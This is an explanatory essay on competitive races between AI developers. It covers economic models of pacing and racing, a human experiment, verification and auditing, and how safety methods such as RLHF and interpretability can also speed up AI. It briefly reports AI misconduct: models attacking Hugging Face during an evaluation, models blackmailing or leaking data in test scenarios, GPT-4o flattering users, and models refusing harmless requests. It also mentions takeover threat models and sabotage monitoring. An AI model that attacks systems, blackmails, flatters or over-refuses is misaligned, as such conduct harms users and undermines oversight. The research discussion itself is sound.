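The example assumes that only the first dangerous system matters. In Gan's model, however, every company's AI adds to the danger, so a company that slows down reduces risk even if it loses the race. Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing companies limits its capability research and the other two choose their best response. Before the limit, all three use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

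| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research if one company adopts it | Risk if one company adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If only one company adopts the 0.06% limit from Gan's common rule, the risk falls by 18 percentage points. Judging by Gan's formula for total hazard, about 14 of those points come from the company's own restraint and only four from its rivals slowing down. But the company arrives about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the market.

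The rivals slow down because each now has a nearly even chance of winning instead of one in three, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But they are still racing each other, and moving a month faster shifts the odds more in a race between two than in a race among three. Each also still ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. As a result, they go much faster than they would if they chose a pace together.

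Even this partial response depends on a large prize. With three companies, rivals slow down after a *small* act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without it. With five companies, the threshold is 15 times that amount. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the threshold, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one company.

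The calculation contradicts the strongest version of the uneven-adoption argument, since risk falls even when two out of three companies refuse to take part. It also supports the post's preference for binding rules. But Gan's model only covers danger during the takeoff period, so it leaves out what a reckless company might do after winning.

### Whether to help the more cautious developer

If it is dangerous for a cautious developer to fall behind, giving it more resources should make everyone safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this idea in a model where someone can offer one developer cheaper computing power. Each developer divides its computing power between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s:

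Performance: p = B × X_p^β

Safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β measure how well each scales with computing power. The exponent θ represents the alignment tax. When θ is large, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its chance of avoiding a disaster, which would harm every developer, is s/(1 + s).

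Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that A is low, so that safety takes a lot of work. They found that subsidizing the more safety-conscious of two developers is better than giving its rival the same subsidy if the two differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the difference is small, subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer often makes a disaster more likely.

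An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Two developers are equally likely to win, and the cautious one has an 80% chance of building its system safely. A subsidy raises the recipient's chance of winning to 60%. If the cautious developer receives it, the rival takes fewer precautions to keep up, and the rival's chance of building safely falls by a fifth. If the rival receives it, the rival is under less pressure, and its chance of building safely rises by a tenth. The cautious developer takes the same precautions in either case.

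| Who receives the subsidy | P(safe) if the rival starts at 70% | P(safe) if the rival starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 75% | 50% |
| The cautious developer | 70% | 54% |
| The rival | 78% | 45% |

A rival that is nearly as careful has a lot of caution to give up in response, and it matters little which of the two developers wins. If the rival is reckless, it has little caution left to give up, and it matters more that the careful developer wins. Jensen and colleagues describe the same response in a variant where developers differ in how costly they think a disaster would be. Helping the *less* worried developer is often better in that variant, because the worried one won't compromise as much on safety to compete.

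If any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, subsidising the more cautious developer doesn't reliably reduce the risk, even when the difference in caution is large. In the example, it would no longer matter who wins, so the subsidy's only effect would be to make the rival cut corners. In practice, the cautious developer might also spend some of the subsidy on safety, which could offset the added risk from the rival.

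A subsidy can also be large enough to end the race. As one developer's computing power becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete and it can devote its resources to safety, so the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%. This result assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win. If a developer also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake, some of the danger would remain.

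Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of inputs, not by proving them, and nobody has measured which inputs describe real companies. Still, the model undermines the assumption that strengthening a slightly safer company must be good. Anyone who supports such a company needs to know how much more careful it is and how its rivals will react.

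### How people respond to a rival who takes risks

Real rivals may not respond as these models predict. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers some evidence on how people respond, because each player could see the opponent's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or lost their partner.

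In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose the safe option and 2 points each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced furthest at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. If a setback occurred, a winner or tied player lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

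These payoffs make caution hard to sustain. If both players always choose safe development in a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. But a player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses safe development wins the whole prize, and would average about 99 points even in the 90% group. The careful player would get less than 9. If both always choose unsafe development in that group, each averages about 7.

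After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the other two. A separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict who would do so, and their opponent's last move predicted this better. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just done so. But pairs may differ in how much risk both players like to take, which would look like imitation. An analysis that allowed for such differences found that the odds rose by only about a third for players who had just chosen safely, an increase that was not quite statistically significant.

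The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but when the player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, being further ahead slightly increased the odds. The simpler analyses found no significant effect of position.

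The experiment gives some support to the idea that a developer's recklessness depends on its rivals' behavior as well as its own character. So a cautious company's visible restraint might make its rivals more careful, or their corner-cutting might weaken its standards. But the experiment cannot show how strongly companies would respond, because they can see much less of one another's safety work than the players could. It also had no player committed to caution whatever the rival did.

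### What a cautious leader can do with its position

A company with a clear lead can adopt safeguards that would make a company level with its rivals fall behind. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes one such plan for a responsible developer between one and 12 months ahead. The developer keeps going until its AI can automate both AI research and safety work, then pauses and uses most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy. It waits that long because more capable systems can do more of the safety work. It keeps part of the lead because the AI will need time to build its successors safely.

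For this to work, the company must be ahead, its leaders must be willing to use up the lead, and a few months of automated research must be enough. The plan itself describes takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. The company must also deal with the rivals that catch up afterwards. It could share its alignment method with them, but developers racing hard would use it only if it took little extra time or money. Otherwise, the company would have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them or sabotage their projects.

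A successful careful company might also change what other companies do. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that companies find it much easier to copy a practice that already works elsewhere than to invent one. If several leading companies adopted a voluntary standard, any that refused would have more trouble attracting staff and customers. Governments could later hire the people who ran the standard and turn it into law. Karnofsky discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns a significant stake in it.

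He considers it a serious risk that standards will slow careful companies and let others overtake them. His answer depends on staff and customers punishing companies that refuse to adopt the standards, or on governments acting before the careful company loses its influence. He also warns that a company can always find a reason to move fast now and promise to do good later, so its supporters need to judge whether its leaders will ever use their position for safety.

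A cautious developer can publish safety methods even if it is behind its competitors. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers a reckless leading company where only ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment. He suggests that responsible companies further behind should perhaps prioritize research those ten could use over reducing the risks from their own AI. The ten would have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little political influence. The company would drop their methods unless they were cheap and created almost no work for anyone else.

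One commenter replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder, and thought the team was more likely to get 0.3% of the computing power. He still expected that useful safety work would be possible with that much. He said the team might also be able to review the actions of the company's internal AI systems afterward, which would disrupt other employees less than checks that delay their work. The disagreement matters for technical research because a method that a careful leader could adopt may be useless to ten people inside a reckless company.

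A cautious developer could go further, stop advancing its own AI and put all its resources into safety methods for whoever overtakes it. In the earlier example, where the two developers' risks were 30% and 60%, this would reduce the overall risk only if the methods brought the reckless developer's risk below 45%. The ai2040 plan includes this option and notes that stopping would also show governments and competitors that the company was serious about the danger. But it considers the option unlikely to be politically feasible, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. It also warns that a company has a selfish reason to believe its rivals wouldn't use its methods, since that belief justifies staying in the race.

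## How technical progress can make developers more willing to slow down

The longer a developer pauses to let safety research catch up, the more money it loses and the further it falls behind its rivals. Faster research shortens the pause, so it can make the developer more willing to stop. This works against risk compensation, in which developers respond to safer methods by taking more risks. Research can also change what developers believe about the danger and help them check whether their rivals are holding back.

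### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh analyse what firms lose by waiting in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g < 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a catastrophe can permanently end both firms' profits.

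Until then, each firm earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both race, each firm's profits grow at the rate α − β. If both practise *pacing*, which means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work can keep up, profits grow at only g(α − β) but nothing can go wrong. Joint pacing is therefore worth more to both firms if

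λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger developers avoid by slowing down, and the right side is the growth they give up. As g rises, they give up less growth.

Slowing down alone costs more. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader can stay at the threshold until the rival catches up, but its growth falls by (1 − g)α and the rival's progress keeps eating into its profits. It gains from doing this for a short time only if

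λ > (1 − g)α

For example, let α be 2, β be 1 and λ be 0.45. If the unit of time is a year, this hazard means a 36% chance of catastrophe in each year above the threshold.

| Speed of safety progress, g | (1 − g)(α − β) | (1 − g)α | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Only pacing |

Pacing becomes stable when g reaches 0.55, and racing stops being stable when g passes 0.775. In every row, the firms care only about profits, but faster safety research changes which behaviour is profitable.

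An arrangement is "stable" here if each firm's plan depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm could gain in any position by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. Firms may still fail to settle on a stable arrangement. "Only pacing" means that a plan to race in every position is not stable, though other arrangements with some danger might be. "Only racing" means that no stable arrangement has the firms pacing forever from a tie at the threshold.

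Firms still race in some cases under the pacing plan. A firm that is behind races until it catches up, so the leader must accept losing its lead. If both firms are too far above the threshold, both race, because waiting would take too long. Fudenberg and Koh use a discount rate of 3 in several examples, which makes a profit one year away worth only 5% of the same profit today. At that rate, level firms would wait up to about five weeks for safety to catch up when g is 0.8, but only one week when g is 0.6. Halving the rate raises these limits to about 14 weeks and three weeks. Faster safety research therefore shortens the wait for any given gap and makes firms willing to wait longer, but firms that are already far above the threshold may still race.

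### Faster safety research and a lower hazard

The same model includes a form of risk compensation. If g is 0.6 and researchers reduce the hazard above the threshold from 0.45 to 0.35, pacing is no longer stable, because 0.35 is below the 0.4 that pacing requires. Firms that had faced no danger would then race, with a 30% chance of catastrophe each year. Research supports restraint if it keeps raising the level of capability that developers can handle safely, but weakens it if it only makes systems that nobody fully understands somewhat less likely to cause a catastrophe.

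If a single breakthrough lifts the threshold without changing how fast it rises, firms can race safely up to the new threshold, but they then face the same choice as before. The breakthrough would help most if firms were already above the threshold, because it would shorten the wait.

Whether technical progress makes developers more willing to slow down depends on whether waiting makes the next step safer. In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm chooses when to stop development for good. Safety does not improve over time in that model, so firms gain nothing by waiting, and a lower hazard raises the limits on how far they go.

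*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety progress is free and doesn't depend on what the firms do. In practice, the firms do much of the safety research, and more capable AI may do some of it. If a pause slowed that research too, the threshold would rise more slowly while the firms were waiting for it to rise, and pacing would be harder to sustain than the table suggests.

### Why very fast safety progress may not end a race

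With a constant hazard, a firm faces the full danger as soon as it crosses the threshold. Both cutoffs then fall to zero as g approaches 1, so fast enough safety research always makes racing unstable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a linear hazard, equal to κ times the frontier's distance above the threshold. Racing firms pull away from the threshold at a speed of only 1 − g, so with a linear hazard, faster safety research reduces both the danger of racing and the growth that firms would give up by pacing.

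As a result, the cutoffs for κ never fall to zero. When α is 2, β is 1 and the discount rate is 3, the formulas imply that if κ is less than 4, racing is stable at every g below 1. If κ is less than 2, pacing is never stable, however fast safety research becomes. Safety research still makes the race much less dangerous. With κ at 3, the chance of catastrophe in the first year of a race that starts at the threshold is 53% when g is 0.5 and 1.5% when g is 0.99. If the race continued indefinitely, a catastrophe would still eventually occur.

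When racing and pacing are both stable, the firms usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if the rival races throughout, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races too. If the rival would join it in pacing after catching up, the leader would do better by slowing down.

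Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These interview answers don't commit either company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

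### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter a race

Tan's paper on the "suicide region", first posted in December 2025, is much less hopeful about self-interest. In the earlier example, each player would rather deploy AGI at an expected loss than let its rival deploy, because a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Tan turns this into two thresholds for V, the value of the prize. If the winner takes everything, a player prefers leading to following when V is above

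I/π

but it expects to gain from deployment only when V is above

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

As before, π is the chance that the system is aligned, I is the investment and D is the harm to each player. If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 1,000, players deploy once the prize is worth more than 20, even though they expect a loss until it is worth 1,020. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, they still deploy above 20, but expect a loss until the prize is worth 10,020.

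Better alignment shrinks the suicide region without making anyone wait. If π rises to 0.9, the second threshold falls from 1,020 to 122, but the first also falls, from 20 to 11, so players deploy sooner. They are safer only because the system they deploy is more likely to work.

The two models differ mainly in whether one player's restraint can change what the other does. Tan's game ends as soon as somebody deploys, so a player that waits cannot reward its rival for waiting or punish it for rushing. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* watch each other and adjust their speed continuously, and a firm that pauses keeps its existing profits and can start again. The loser in Tan's game gets nothing, while a firm that falls behind in the other model loses profits gradually. If the winner had to share half the prize, Tan's suicide region would disappear.

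The models disagree partly because Tan varies how bad the catastrophe is, while the pacing model varies how quickly it strikes. A likelier catastrophe deters Tan's players somewhat, because they are less likely to enjoy the prize. Halving π doubles the value at which they deploy. And in the pacing model, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will also race unless the hazard is above the higher cutoff.

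Tan's assumption about the prize is open to doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the winner a large advantage in some versions of their model, but still find that pausing can be in each state's own interest if the catastrophe would be bad enough. In the model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses takes every precaution and causes none. Each state's choice affects how safe the winner's system will be, so the danger gives it a reason to pause. A state with a large lead might pause and still win.

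In their model, both states race if the catastrophe would not be bad enough compared with the prize, especially when they are nearly level. If the catastrophe would be worse, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the other state tries to overtake it. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that a ban is feasible. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which would be true only if researchers could use the time to solve the technical problem.

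Today's competition looks more like the pacing model than Tan's. Companies release new systems repeatedly, can see much of what their rivals release, and still earn money when they fall behind. Tan's assumptions would fit better if one company came close to a system that could permanently disempower everyone else. The arguments for restraint would then be weakest just before the most dangerous deployment.

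### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

Companies develop and use models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only at deployment, so a firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone responds, and it keeps that lead during the race that follows.

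When both racing and pacing would be stable without a lag, pacing stays stable only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.45 and a discount rate of 3, the longest such lag is about 20 days when g is 0.6 and about three and a half months when g is 0.7. When g is 0.8, pacing is stable with any lag. Faster safety research therefore makes an agreement more resistant to secrecy, because a firm that cheats gains less before its rival notices.

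These figures are based on the assumption that a model creates danger only after deployment. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in an evaluation, so an internal model can do harm while rival firms know nothing about it and therefore can't respond to the danger.

Slow detection also discourages a firm from stopping first. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger from its rival. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes stable and a catastrophe is certain, even where both firms would have stopped had there been no delay.

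More transparency doesn't always help, though. If the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, quicker detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, since it will soon know and can then stop too. This can break an arrangement in which both stop immediately, until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. Tan expects a different problem late in a race. Proof that a rival is far behind lets the leader take its time, but proof that a rival is about to deploy could push a trailing player to release an unsafe system first. Verification is therefore most useful if it starts early and shows how rivals are holding back as well as how capable their systems are.

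Outside evaluators could shorten the lag by monitoring internal research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, placing an evaluator inside a company. Current practice falls well short of continuous monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack standard features of audits in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that can withstand deception by the company.

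Better ways to monitor chips or audit a model without exposing trade secrets could make a company more willing to slow down by showing that its rivals had done so, even though these tools would not align any system. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks, and suggests protecting employees who report on whether their employers' claims are true. It also notes that a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, which may make computing hardware easier to track than research.

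### Findings that changed a decision

Regulators can also use evidence of danger to write specific requirements. The best-documented recent case concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thought detailed laws might impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. California, New York and Illinois passed such laws.

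Mythos Preview then showed that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity. Amodei calls it perhaps the most emblematic evidence that it was time for binding rules. Anthropic proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

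This finding changed a company's position, but the proposal was not yet a rule. Amodei had suspected for years that such dangers would appear, so the evidence may have changed his view of the timing more than his view of the risk. The evidence also came from a more capable model rather than from progress in alignment. Advances in capability also partly prompted his later call for pacing. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop even if democracies did. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow down, and the first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. Critics of pacing warn that government intervention could protect established companies from competition, so Amodei's account of what changed his mind may leave out a commercial motive.

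Other findings had less effect. OpenAI's research on monitoring written reasoning may have led the company to limit Astra's cheaper design, but not to abandon it. GPT-4o also flattered users, even though, in Casper's view, researchers already knew how to prevent this.

The difference may be whether rivals would have faced the same restriction. Amodei's proposal would bind every developer of powerful models, while OpenAI would have had to give up the cheaper design on its own. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but this is what the race models would predict. A finding is more likely to produce restraint if it also leads to a rule that covers rivals.

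Companies can try to keep themselves from ignoring bad test results by deciding in advance how to respond. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for several developers to pause in response to dangerous test results, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Actual commitments have been weaker. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 20 companies eventually agreed to publish policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks, but by METR's 2025 count only 12 had.

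Better tests also make legal penalties more practical. Tan suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without independent safety certification. This can work only if someone has a test good enough to certify a system as safe. Only the developer that deploys would pay the penalty, so it would not cancel out as the harm from a shared catastrophe does. Removing the suicide region would require a deposit of twice the harm that a catastrophe does to each player, which no company could afford, but a smaller deposit would still make players wait for a larger prize.

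Evidence can also speed up a race. Tan expects that a limited disaster would not deter the players by itself, and could make a player hurry if that player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Mythos Preview may have had both effects, since Amodei also says it proves that AI models are "tools of global and national strategic consequence", which is a reason both to be cautious and to want a better model than anyone else. In the pacing model with g at 0.6, suppose a demonstration convinces both firms that their own progress is more profitable than they thought, so α rises from 2 to 2.5. Pacing would then be stable only if the hazard were at least 0.6, instead of 0.4. A demonstration therefore encourages restraint only if it raises the firms' estimate of the danger enough to outweigh the larger reward.

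Even firms that agreed about the danger would need to know when it was safe to continue. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asked companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Real companies have no agreed measure of it, so a company that thought the threshold had risen could speed up in good faith and appear to its rivals to be cheating.

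## Alignment methods that also speed up AI or serve harmful users

Safety research can make AI more dangerous even if developers' attitudes stay the same. A method that makes AI more useful attracts customers and investors, which can lead someone to build a dangerous system sooner. A method that makes AI obey whoever controls it will also work for a dictator or a terrorist. Researchers call both problems *dual use*, but they need different remedies. For example, slower publication might reduce the first problem, and control over who can run powerful systems might reduce the second.

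### How RLHF made chatbots easier to sell

A language model that has only learned to predict internet text may respond to a question with a poem, a rant or more questions. To turn it into an assistant with RLHF, developers usually first train it on good example answers. People then compare the model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Guest and colleagues point out that the same procedure can teach a model to write better summaries and to decline harmful requests.

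Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and saw it as a first step towards training AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after release. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly declared a "code red" and moved much more of its effort into AI products. Critics concluded that a safety project had helped start a commercial race.

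Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers need to build the simple version before they can study its deeper failures, and that more ambitious methods use the same components. He also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was profitable. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

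Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of that to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

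There were two rough tests of this disagreement. The first compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly rated answers, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, though they may also have learned from different data. The second was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which outsiders guessed had not gone through RLHF. It was so hostile to users that Habryka called it economically unviable. But Sydney also repeated itself more than other models trained without RLHF, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

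Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only slightly but prevent many of its worst ones. A company that fears a scandal will pay close attention to the worst answers when it decides whether to release a product. If so, RLHF mattered more commercially than would be expected from the modest difference in average quality.

### What the acceleration cost and what it bought

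Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it. Christiano found that plausible. He estimated that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards AGI and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. If RLHF accounts for half of ChatGPT's effect, then by these estimates it brought AGI forward by between a few days and eight weeks.

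RLHF was worth developing if it advanced safety research by more than the time it took away by speeding up AI. Christiano acknowledged as a serious problem that most of the methods that build on RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop it and studied other things in the meantime. He had expected some of these methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

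One critic objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argued in his defence, then his work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, but that is true of the harm too. His better answer was that safety researchers could study RLHF for several years before it had much commercial value, so they gained a longer head start than the companies did. That argument does not apply to a method that companies can sell as soon as it works.

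Christiano also doubted that withholding RLHF would have gained much useful time. He thought people would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested more abruptly once they noticed. He expected most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he valued extra years with weak systems less.

RLHF may also hide warning signs of misalignment. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to use it on Sydney may have been good for the world, because Sydney's behaviour made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. Better training might have fixed the visible fault, but with a technique that would fail on more capable systems. Christiano replied that companies would have hidden such faults with cruder fixes if RLHF had not existed.

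He thought there was a better case against safety researchers having helped to train large language models at all. Guest and colleagues similarly note that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all started them partly out of concern about AI risk. If those companies sped up AI more than RLHF did, most of the damage came from where safety researchers chose to work, and avoiding RLHF would have prevented little of it.

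### Interpretability and AI-assisted oversight

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its answers. They hope to detect deception that isn't apparent from those answers, but understanding a model better may also help developers improve it. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 design for handling longer texts, which its inventors wrote "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. Guest and colleagues still expect such accidental contributions to be small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

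Sceptics doubt that the 2023 design mattered much and know of no major advance in capability that depended on interpretability. Others suspect that interpretability has influenced how engineers think about neural networks, which would be hard to trace. Interpretability work also trains young researchers in skills that capability teams want, and it could help companies comply with laws that require AI decisions to be explainable. So far it seems to have sped up AI much less than RLHF has, but its effect may grow if the tools start to help engineers fix their models.

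AI-assisted oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not check alone, overlaps more directly with capability research. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. The paper that proposed debate as a safety method also described how it could improve accuracy at classifying images. Another proposal resembles the technique that made DeepMind's AlphaGo better at the board game Go.

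Whether an AI critic also makes models more capable depends on how developers use it. If they train a model to avoid the mistakes the critic finds in computer code, they get a better programmer. If they use the critic only to raise an alarm when a model seems to be sabotaging its work, they get a safer system but not a more skilful one. Publishing the critic lets other developers use it for either purpose.

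### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of test results that best separated the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

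| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −50% |
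| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present that score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*.

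They also concluded that theoretical work on alignment is a bad guide to research, but their correlations don't establish that. Theorists worry about systems that behave well until they can seize power, which could be a real problem even though none of these benchmarks tests for it.

Newer studies find a similar overlap. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks with usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability more closely than they tracked one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Part of BBQ, a well-known bias test, matched reasoning tests more closely than it matched other bias tests, probably because a model that reasons badly can give the same wrong answer as a prejudiced one. That part of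 BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for recent commercial releases.

In tests of refusal, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and capability did not explain the pattern. How readily a model refuses seems to depend more on its developer's choices than on its capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. It measured capability with tests of general and scientific knowledge. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to complete more of the ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such acts was −0.44. It weakened to −0.16 in a larger group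 of 40 models, though that change could be due to chance. Capability had almost no correlation with resisting jailbreaks in the smaller group and a modest positive one in the larger group.

Models from different developers also differed in safety when their knowledge scores were similar. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it in how they ranked on resisting jailbreaks. The study does not show why, but the result is consistent with safety depending partly on what developers are willing to do.

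*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. A similar step between two Gemini models added 0.61 points for capability and 0.11 for avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability much more than general improvements in capability would predict. Researchers can therefore still do useful safety work other than making models smarter.

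These correlations compare different models, so they mainly show which problems are likely to shrink as models improve, not whether a particular method speeds up AI. To measure a method's direct effect on capability, researchers have to apply it to one model and test that model before and after. Even that can miss the commercial effect. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some benchmarks, yet it also helped create a hugely popular product.

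### When the system obeys the wrong person

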